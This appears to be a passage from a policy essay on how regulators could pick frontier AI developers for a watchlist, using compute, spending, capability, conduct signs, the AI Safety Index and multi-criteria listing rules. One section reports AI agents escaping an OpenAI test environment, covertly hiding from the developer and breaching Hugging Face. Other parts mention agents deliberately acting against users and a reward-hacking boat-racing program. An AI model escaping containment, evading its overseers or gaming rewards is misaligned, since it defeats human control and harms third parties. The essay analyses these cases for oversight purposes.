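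The same principles exempt models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because often nobody can trace the compute behind them and everyone can use them anyway. A company could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it. Counting anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the new project began would address this.

Newer models also use more compute after training, each time they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before answering and does better the longer it reasons. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Counting training compute more accurately cannot fix this, because answering users is not training. *Governing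 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a similar point about the EU's threshold, which refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Regulators would have to interpret that phrase very broadly to cover the reasoning a model does when it answers.

Splitting the work between companies is easier to stop. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023, compared it to breaking up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Courts and regulators already have similar tools, such as the common control tests in banking law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these to work well here because so few companies are at the frontier that an evasive restructuring would be obvious. A gap remains when one company publishes a partly trained model and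 another, with no contract between them, continues training it.

Under the other accounting principles, developers may use reasonable estimates but must file an itemised report that an auditor can check, and regulators should revisit the rules regularly. Cost and compute should each trigger coverage separately, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, paying people to write text costs more than generating it by machine but avoids the large amount of compute that generation uses. Developers may also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, because otherwise safety tests could push a careful developer over the threshold. This exemption is the easiest to abuse, since much safety work also makes models more useful, so the developer would have to justify each item.

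### Total compute used

A regulator that counts all the chips a developer uses does not have to decide which operations belong to which model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five companies were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

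OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a list of chip owners would miss two of the three largest users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead estimates OpenAI's chip use from the 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed its computing drew. It converts this power into chips using Nvidia's sales and the power consumption of each chip type, which gives 1.74 million chips. A check based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for 2024, giving about 506,000 and 384,000 chips.

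The estimate is much less certain for a laboratory inside a larger company. DeepMind's 90 per cent interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and advertising. Total compute also includes serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a popular product can raise the figure without any new research. These errors are tolerable for an initial screening, since the regulator only needs to know whether a developer is large.

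### The case for covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules should apply to companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could also base the threshold on compute spending alone.

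Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some risks come from the developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent that knows little about biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that knows a lot about them. The argument is persuasive, but it supports rules about a company's whole conduct more than it supports a spending test, because, as they accept, a law could cover the whole company once it had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. A watchlist already lists developers rather than models, so it can take these risks into account whichever indicator it uses.

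They also hold that training compute is getting worse as a proxy and that nobody has found a better property of models to replace it. Besides reasoning, they point to cases where it is unclear what compute to count. For example, a company might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold, and it is unclear whether the law should cover the new model. A test for dangerous behaviour would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for danger. That incentive weakens as the consequences of being listed become lighter.

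Although the list of leading companies changes slowly, their budgets are growing so quickly that a spending threshold of $1 billion would become outdated nearly as fast as one in FLOP. This weakens the further premise that lawmakers would seldom have to revise a spending threshold because companies change more slowly than models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, compared with fivefold for training compute. In 2023, a $1 billion threshold might even have missed Anthropic, depending on how much the company spent on salaries and other research costs.

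Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that frontier development is so expensive that only a few companies can afford it, including five to ten in the United States. If so, a high threshold covers those companies, exempts start-ups and saves the regulator time. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the test would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, and say they have no very good answer to this problem. They would still want special rules for the leading developers, whose models may be dangerous in new ways.

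### California's objection, and the best reply

Three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan published, Bommasani and colleagues called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Such thresholds can miss important developers that are small. OpenAI and Anthropic are small companies by headcount, and DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. The thresholds can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

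The best reply is that the objection applies to customary measures of business size that ignore how the AI industry works, such as the number of employees, and not to spending on AI research. A bank with 100,000 staff and a small AI team would spend far less than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research, while OpenAI's research compute alone cost several times that in 2024.

The reply does not deal with DeepSeek, though. DeepSeek's famous $6 million figure left out much larger costs, but the full research compute bills of comparable companies are now public, and they are still small. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's at $216 million and MiniMax's at $141 million over a year. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders' publications and model outputs, and skip experiments that the leaders had to pay for. How much this saves is uncertain. MiniMax puts a larger share of its research compute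 into final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using training compute alone, because the compute a model needs varies with the kind of data it handles, falls as methods improve, and doesn't indicate how widely people will use the model. They suggest compute may work best as a low-effort initial filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look, which is nearly the purpose of a watchlist. Using compute this way is also compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which allows for triggers that combine spending with compute. Because being listed places little burden on a developer, a regulator could set the spending threshold well below $1 billion. At $100 million of research compute a year, both Z.ai and MiniMax would have qualified.

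Revenue is a poorer guide to the scale of a developer's research than spending is. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 90 cents on research compute for every dollar it earned in 2025. MiniMax spent $2.70 per dollar earned in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent almost $7 in the first six. Ranking the three by revenue makes the Chinese companies' research look far smaller than it was. A revenue threshold still makes sense as a way to spare start-ups the cost of compliance, a use that Bommasani and colleagues accept.

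### Measured capability

Capability is a more direct measure of what regulators want to know than any budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition moves with the technology, so nobody has to keep raising a numerical threshold. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based specifically on dangerous capabilities. EU law already partly takes capability into account, since a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

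Capability is hard to measure because a model's score depends on the software around it and on how long it is allowed to reason, so two competent testers can get different results from the same model. A model built for biology might score badly on general tests and still be dangerous, which is why Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They also warn that relative definitions give odd results when the pace of progress changes, because a slowdown could leave very few systems covered.

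Recent tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest that the measurement is good enough for an initial screening. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, using its own index, put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. On general capability, it found an average lag of about four months for the best open-weight models since January. These estimates differ too much to rank two close rivals, but all are well under a year, so the developer would count as frontier on any of them.

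### Users and dependent systems

The number of users indicates how much damage a failure could do. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on one system, an attacker who finds a way to manipulate it can cause trouble in many places at once, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's AI Act lets the regulator consider reach when designating a model, and mentions 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact.

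The type of use matters as well as the amount. A model that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare payment may deserve more attention than one that gives recipes to ten times as many users. A popular app may run on another company's model, in which case its owner is not a frontier developer. A company that keeps its best model for its own research has no outside users of that model to count, although the state laws specifically cover the risks of such internal use.

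### Three hard cases

A car manufacturer with $100 billion in revenue and a small team training language models would rank near the top of any list based on revenue or headcount. It would not appear on a list based on training compute, measured capability or spending on general-purpose AI, although the spending measure works only if the company's accounts separate this work from other projects such as driver assistance.

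That separation matters greatly for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI estimates own about a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch guesses that their frontier laboratories use roughly half of that share. The legal tools against splitting were made for costs spread over several companies, so they do not help if a single company books research under advertising or cloud services. Training compute and capability are more useful here because they are properties of the model, however the company accounts for it.

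A well-funded laboratory with no product is the opposite case. It has no revenue, no users and no released model for outsiders to test. Total compute and research spending are the only indicators likely to reveal it early. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording helps here because it covers planned spending, so the laboratory would have to come forward before its first large training run. A regulator could compare the plan with the cloud contracts that the laboratory has to sign before that run.

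Z.ai is the hardest case. According to CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was well below the best closed American models. Yet Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of 2025, and in the year to June 2025 it spent about a fifth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold on research compute. It may have spent far more by the time it released GLM-5.2 a year later, but a regulator relying on published accounts would have seen only the older figures. It is also impossible to count the users of a model that people run on their own machines.

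Measured capability does identify Z.ai, but outsiders can usually test an open-weight model only after its release, when nobody can recall the copies. A watchlist can partly make up for this delay because it lists developers rather than individual models. A regulator could use the results for GLM-5.2 to put Z.ai on the list, then ask the company about GLM-5.3 before its release.

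## Indicators of conduct and the problem of judging intent

Indicators of scale would probably put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai on the same list, although they run their safety work very differently. A regulator that wants to tell careful developers from careless or deceptive ones also needs indicators of conduct. It would most like to know what a developer intends, but nobody can measure intent directly, and people who worry about a company's intent do not always mean the same thing by it.

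### Four meanings of risky intent

Some people judge a developer's intent by its declared goals. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that frontier companies are working to automate the labour of their own engineers and researchers. Critics may regard that goal, or the larger one of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), as dangerous in itself. Such goals are easy to observe because companies announce them to attract investors and staff. But they are legal, and so many leading developers share them that they hardly distinguish one company from another.

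Others use "intent" to mean a willingness to accept danger. If managers learn that a test environment isn't secure and run a dangerous test there anyway, they have accepted the danger, even if they hope nothing will go wrong. To show this, a regulator needs evidence of what the managers knew at the time.

A developer may also plan to evade oversight, for example by hiding a training run, moving a project into a subsidiary to stay below a threshold, or giving inspectors false figures. It could do all this while believing that its models are safe.

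A careless developer neither wants nor expects an accident, so carelessness is not really intent. Regulators still have reason to worry about it, because an accident at a careless company can do as much damage as one at a reckless company.

Each of these problems calls for a different response. A legislature should decide whether a goal is too dangerous to pursue. If a company accepts too much danger, someone outside it needs a say in its decisions, whereas a careless company may need only clearer standards and regular inspections. Inspections achieve little against a company determined to evade oversight, unless the regulator has data the company does not control, such as its power consumption.

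In a paper on how governments could verify an international ban on some kinds of AI research, Scher assesses risk without judging motive. An organisation is high-risk if its expertise and resources make it relatively likely to carry out banned research that matters. OpenAI qualifies, although Scher also gives it as an example of a generally law-abiding organisation. This approach doesn't require accusing anyone, but it relies again on the indicators of scale and cannot distinguish between two companies of the same size.

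### The argument for proxies

The argument for watching conduct is that outsiders cannot see a developer's intent, but some observable conduct is more common among developers whose intent is risky, so such conduct is a good enough reason to look more closely. Treasury similarly treats one-sided currency purchases as a sign that a country's purpose deserves investigation.

A developer's intent is hidden mainly when a regulator is deciding whom to watch. Decisions leave traces in emails, minutes and staff warnings, which a court can order a company to produce. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's office, announces a lawsuit over ChatGPT that accuses the company of ignoring safety warnings and suppressing internal ones. If Florida can prove this, the warnings will show what OpenAI knew, and so whether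 it was careless or accepted a danger. Even complete records may leave room for argument, because managers at the same company may disagree about whether a decision was reckless or well judged.

Some conduct is plausibly more common among risky developers, but nobody has measured this, and competition makes the difference harder to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that even well-meaning developers have competitive reasons to neglect risks that fall mostly on others. It cites reports that leading AI companies rushed out products, suppressed whistleblowers and fell short of commitments to invest in safety. A company might do these things because it fears a rival's next release or because it cares nothing for safety. Such conduct is therefore good evidence that a company is under pressure but much weaker evidence of its intent.

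Suspicious conduct justifies scrutiny only as long as being listed has minor consequences. Scher reasons similarly about lie detectors. Scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening staff, but they could still be useful for prompting further investigation.

Some conduct justifies scrutiny without any inference about intent. If a developer refuses to let outsiders test its model, they cannot confirm that the model is safe, whatever the reason for the refusal. Repeated incidents are a reason to examine a company's safeguards even if everyone there means well. Signs like these give a regulator stronger grounds for scrutiny than staff departures, which matter only as evidence of something else.

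### Seven signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements that announce a risky goal or dismiss danger | Declared goal, accepted danger | Marketing, or a sincere belief that the risk is small |
| Refusal of outside testing | Evasion, carelessness | Fear of leaks, or doubts about the tester |
| Missing or late safety reports | Carelessness, evasion | Too few staff, or a home country whose law asks for something else |
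| Hiring or procurement that departs from the stated roadmap | Evasion | Growing sales, a change of plan or an unannounced product |
| Departures of safety staff | Accepted danger | Better offers elsewhere, or a reorganisation |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Evasion, accepted danger | A dismissal on other grounds, which the employer may be unable to discuss |
| Repeated incidents | Carelessness | More testing and more honest reporting |

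Public statements are the easiest of these signs to collect but among the least reliable. The best collection of evidence on them is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, has experts grade nine AI companies. It found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation were inconsistent with those reassurances. It therefore called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice. Regulators should give little weight to a developer's promises to be careful.

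A broken or weakened promise is more informative. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The innocent explanation is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. The Index's reviewers replied that if every company reasons this way, none will stop, resulting in a race to the bottom. Both arguments can be right, so a weakened pledge may show that a company now accepts more danger without showing that it has become indifferent to it.

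Nuclear non-proliferation offers a useful precedent for judging developers that refuse outside testing. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate in that field can count as a presumed violation, and that a treaty could also make the refusal itself a violation. But states have agreed to nuclear inspections, while an AI developer that turns down a voluntary test has broken no rule. Milder forms of refusal are also common. The Index found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some developers paid their outside testers. A regulator could get a clearer signal by formally requesting tests, with protection for trade secrets, and recording who still refuses.

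Four of the nine companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, have not published a safety framework. Chinese law may partly explain this for the first three. China requires algorithm filings and security assessments before release, and its companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones. This does not explain why Mistral, a French company, has not published a framework. A late report is easier to interpret than a missing one if the regulator compares it with the developer's earlier reports, because the developer's size and country stay the same.

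Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for secret projects by tracking chip rentals and hiring. This would reveal large purchases but miss much research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Comparing purchases with a company's published roadmap also gives the company a reason to keep the roadmap vague, because it can never depart from a vague one.

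Staff departures raise a similar problem. Simply counting them would favour a developer with no safety staff over one with a large safety team, which will lose people every year. The Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example. It would make more sense to look at the share of senior safety staff who leave and the reasons they give. Even then, a lack of criticism from former staff may mean little, since the Index reports that Meta has actively enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

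Retaliation is the strongest sign in the table when a regulator can prove it, because a company has few good reasons to punish an employee for a truthful warning. It also discourages others from coming forward, which makes every other problem harder to detect. But proof is slow and often disputed. The Index's reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud fell short of their policies. They found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and disagreed about whether that counted in the companies' favour. The lack of cases may mean that employees had nothing to report or that they had no safe way to report it.

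Incidents are common enough that a single one is weak evidence about a company's conduct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's May 2026 report drew on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all agreed to be examined. A developer with no known incidents may simply not have been examined.

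### How much a sign should count

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to weigh such signs. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers have risky intent, and that 60 per cent of risky developers refuse outside testing but only 20 per cent of the others do. Out of 100 developers, 10 are risky, and 6 of those refuse. Of the remaining 90, 18 refuse. That makes 24 refusals, 6 of them from risky developers, so a developer that refuses has a 25 per cent chance of being risky:

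P(risky | sign) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

A second sign of equal strength, independent of the refusal, appears in 60 per cent of the 6 risky developers and 20 per cent of the 18 others. That is 3.6 in each group, so the probability rises to 50 per cent. The arithmetic is quicker with odds. They start at 1 to 9, and each sign multiplies them by 60/20, or 3, giving 1 to 3 after the first sign and 1 to 1 after the second.

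The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior:

| Prior | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% |

With a 10 per cent prior, three out of four developers that show one sign are harmless. That error rate would be unacceptable for imposing a fine but may be reasonable for sending a letter with questions. The absence of the sign lowers the probability that a developer is risky only from 10 per cent to about 5, because 4 of the 76 developers that accept outside testing are still risky.

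The assumption most likely to fail is that the signs are independent. A small company might turn away outside testers and publish its reports late simply because its safety team is overworked. Suppose that, among developers that refuse testing, 70 per cent of the risky ones and 50 per cent of the others also publish late. A late report then raises the probability that such a developer is risky only from 25 to 32 per cent. A regulator that treated the signs as independent would put it at 50 per cent.

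All these percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and there is no agreed record of which ones had risky intent, just as there is none for currency manipulators. The calculation is still useful for rejecting weak indicators. An indicator's strength depends on how much more common it is among risky developers than among the rest. If 95 per cent of risky developers have had an agent incident, but so have 90 per cent of the rest, an incident raises the probability that a developer is risky from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent.

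### The AI Safety Index as a test case

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers on their conduct twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its domain grades, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

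| Developer | Overall score | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that did not. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, but that is too small a part of the score to explain the pattern. Perhaps companies with good practices are more willing to describe them, or perhaps the experts could give credit only for what they could see. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies report, and it leaves out some important matters,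 such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

This weakness is less serious for a regulator than it sounds, because an unexplained silence is a fair reason to question a company, even though it is weak evidence that the company is unsafe.

The scoring method would need more work. The six domains count equally, so the ten information-sharing indicators together carry the same weight as the four governance indicators. The experts' individual grades are confidential, and no fixed weights link the evidence to the result, so a developer could not check why it had received a D instead of a C. A public authority would have to give reasons that the developer could challenge. It would also have to ignore small differences, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

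Some indicators measure agreement with a policy position more than safe conduct. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A campaigning organisation is entitled to use this indicator, but a regulator that used it would be watchlisting companies partly for their opinions.

Mistral, which releases open-weight models, objected that the Index does not suit how it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly valid for indicators such as whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which is much harder once users have their own copy of the model. It does not apply to whistleblower protection or a plan for handling extreme risks, where Mistral also received an F.

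The Index may be most useful for following one company over time. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. Nationality or business model could more easily explain a difference between two companies than a change in one. New evidence or a new panel member could still account for part of xAI's change.

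### When a proxy drifts from its purpose

Even a good indicator can stop working once a rule depends on it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI research, where developers often reward a system for something easy to measure instead of what they want. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

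A misspecified rule can produce false positives, false negatives or both. The article illustrates this with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, meant to ensure safe driving. The limit forbids driving at 60 even when it is safe, and allows driving at 50 even when it is dangerous. It is still a sensible rule, because drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. An imperfect proxy is therefore acceptable if the benefits of its simplicity outweigh the errors it causes.

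Some proxies fail because the people they bind try to get around them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so it was never technically in orbit. Other proxies fail because technology changes. An American law of 1992 imposed royalties on devices that made digital copies of music, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When portable MP3 players appeared a few years later, a court held that the law did not apply to them.

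A published AI safety framework may already be losing its value as a sign that a developer has thought about when it would stop. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Four of those five have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. An indicator that recorded only whether a framework exists would have shown steady improvement while one of the most important commitments in the frameworks weakened.

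In Bayesian terms, drift makes an indicator weaker evidence of risk, because risky developers start to look like the rest. If risky developers learn to publish on time, so that only 20 per cent of them are late, the same share as other developers, a late report no longer helps the regulator identify them. The most deceptive developer may even have the best records. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, argue that the pressure to adapt to measurement is already strong, because developers now organise whole pipelines around public tests and safety audits. They criticise the usual remedy of replacing each test that stops working with a better one, because regulators are then always catching up with behaviour that their own tests helped to create. They want oversight systems that can detect when their own measurements are losing accuracy.

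A regulator could test its indicators by occasionally examining a few developers that show no warning signs. If it finds as many problems among them as among the listed companies, its indicators have stopped working. For the drafting stage, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using as few proxies as possible, reviewing them often, and writing the rule's purpose into its text. For a watchlist, the last of these would mean recording beside each indicator whether it stands for carelessness, accepted danger or evasion. Later officials could then see when an indicator no longer served its purpose.

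### OpenAI's agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when AI agents escaped the test environment. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through a series of systems unnoticed for two months.

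These facts are strong evidence of weak safeguards, because the barriers failed and so did the monitoring that should have caught the failure. The same facts are poor evidence that OpenAI had bad intent. OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. The agents coordinated in secret, but they were hiding from OpenAI, and a model's evasion of its developer's controls does not show that the developer plans to evade the law.

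Public officials have interpreted the incident differently. A coalition of states sees it as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which amounts to an accusation of carelessness. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, goes further. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both claims are still compatible with carelessness, since a company can fail to foresee what it should have foreseen. But Bonta also said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing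 OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, which accuses the company of accepting danger.

Showing that managers knew the models were dangerous would not be enough to prove that accusation, because such tests are meant to find out how dangerous a model is. The accusation depends mainly on whether managers knew that the test environment could not contain the models. No court has yet ruled on the case.

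According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. METR's count supports this, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. This defence makes the incident weaker evidence that OpenAI is worse than its rivals, but it also makes it harder for any developer to say that it did not foresee the danger.

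The number of incidents is similarly ambiguous. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, not all of them confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Ranking developers by such totals would reward those that keep poor records. A regulator would do better to compare how serious the incidents were, how long each developer took to notice them, and whether the same failure recurred after a supposed fix.

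The Index is a useful comparison because it stopped collecting evidence about five weeks before the break-in. It ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests. A developer that runs more dangerous tests has more opportunities for one to go wrong, so the high rank is consistent with the incident. The Index had also criticised OpenAI for using a model widely inside the company before outside testing was complete. This was a related weakness, but the score did not reflect how serious it could be.

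OpenAI's behaviour after the incident may be better evidence about evasion than the incident itself, but it is mixed. The company announced the break-in two days after noticing it, and let three researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate in its offices. But it set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack, and gave the researchers only a few days on site. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

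METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. That would make incidents at different developers easier to compare. METR's questions are mainly about the models, such as which safeguards were active and how training led to the misbehaviour. A regulator would also need to ask what the developer's staff had warned about before the test, and who decided to go ahead, to find out whether the developer had been careless or had accepted the danger.

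## Rules for combining several indicators into one decision

Most developers will meet some of a regulator's indicators and not others. One company may train enormous models and welcome every outside tester, while a much smaller one turns testers away and keeps having the same accident. The listing rule determines whether either goes on the watchlist, so two regulators with identical data can produce different lists.

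### Five kinds of listing rule

| Rule | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria required | A developer must meet every criterion | California's large tier (compute and revenue) | Staying below one threshold is enough to escape |
| Any one sufficient | A single criterion is enough | Casper and colleagues' proposal that cost or compute should each trigger coverage | Each added criterion brings more false positives |
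| k of n | A developer must meet at least k of the n criteria | Treasury's two of three | Overlapping indicators count twice |
| Weighted score | The regulator multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off | Scores for the world's largest banks | Somebody has to justify the weights |
| Presumption with discretion | A simple test decides most cases, but companies can argue against the result and officials can add others | The EU's AI Act | Companies find it harder to predict |

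Requiring all criteria and accepting any one are both special cases of k of n, with k set to n or to 1.

Even a rule with a single criterion leaves some room for judgement. In 2026, the European Commission applied the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users to ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. But the Commission first had to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission concluded ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers queries partly by searching the web.

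### What counting indicators achieves

Suppose a regulator has five indicators. Each one is present in 70 per cent of the developers that need scrutiny and in 10 per cent of those that do not. Suppose also that the indicators are independent within each group, so that knowing one tells the regulator nothing about the others. The probability that exactly j of the five are present is then

P(j) = C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j)

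where p is 0.7 or 0.1 and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators out of five. For a developer that needs scrutiny, the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2, or 31 per cent. The chances of exactly four and exactly five are 36 and 17 per cent. Together they give an 84 per cent chance of at least three.

The last column of the table applies these percentages to an invented industry of 40 developers, 10 of which need scrutiny.

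| Indicators required | Listed, of those that need scrutiny | Listed, of those that do not | Expected listings: correct and mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99.8% | 41% | 10.0 and 12.3 |
| 2 or more | 97% | 8% | 9.7 and 2.4 |
| 3 or more | 84% | 1% | 8.4 and 0.3 |
| 4 or more | 53% | 0.05% | 5.3 and 0.01 |
| All 5 | 17% | 0.001% | 1.7 and almost none |

A regulator that used only one of these indicators would list 70 per cent of the developers that need scrutiny and 10 per cent of the rest. If it required at least two of the five indicators, it would list more of the developers that need scrutiny and fewer of the others. Requiring at least three would also improve both rates. Moving the threshold on a single indicator cannot improve both, which is the basic case for a multi-criteria watchlist.

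Requiring a developer to meet all five criteria misses five in six of the developers that need scrutiny, because each has five chances to fall short. Requiring only one criterion flags too many, and most developers on the resulting list don't need scrutiny.

Whether to require two indicators or three depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the invented industry, lowering the requirement from three to two finds about 1.3 more developers that need scrutiny, but also lists about 2.2 more that do not. That seems worthwhile if a mistaken listing leads only to some letters and meetings while a missed developer might cause a disaster. It seems less worthwhile if investors treat the list as a blacklist.

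### Overlapping indicators

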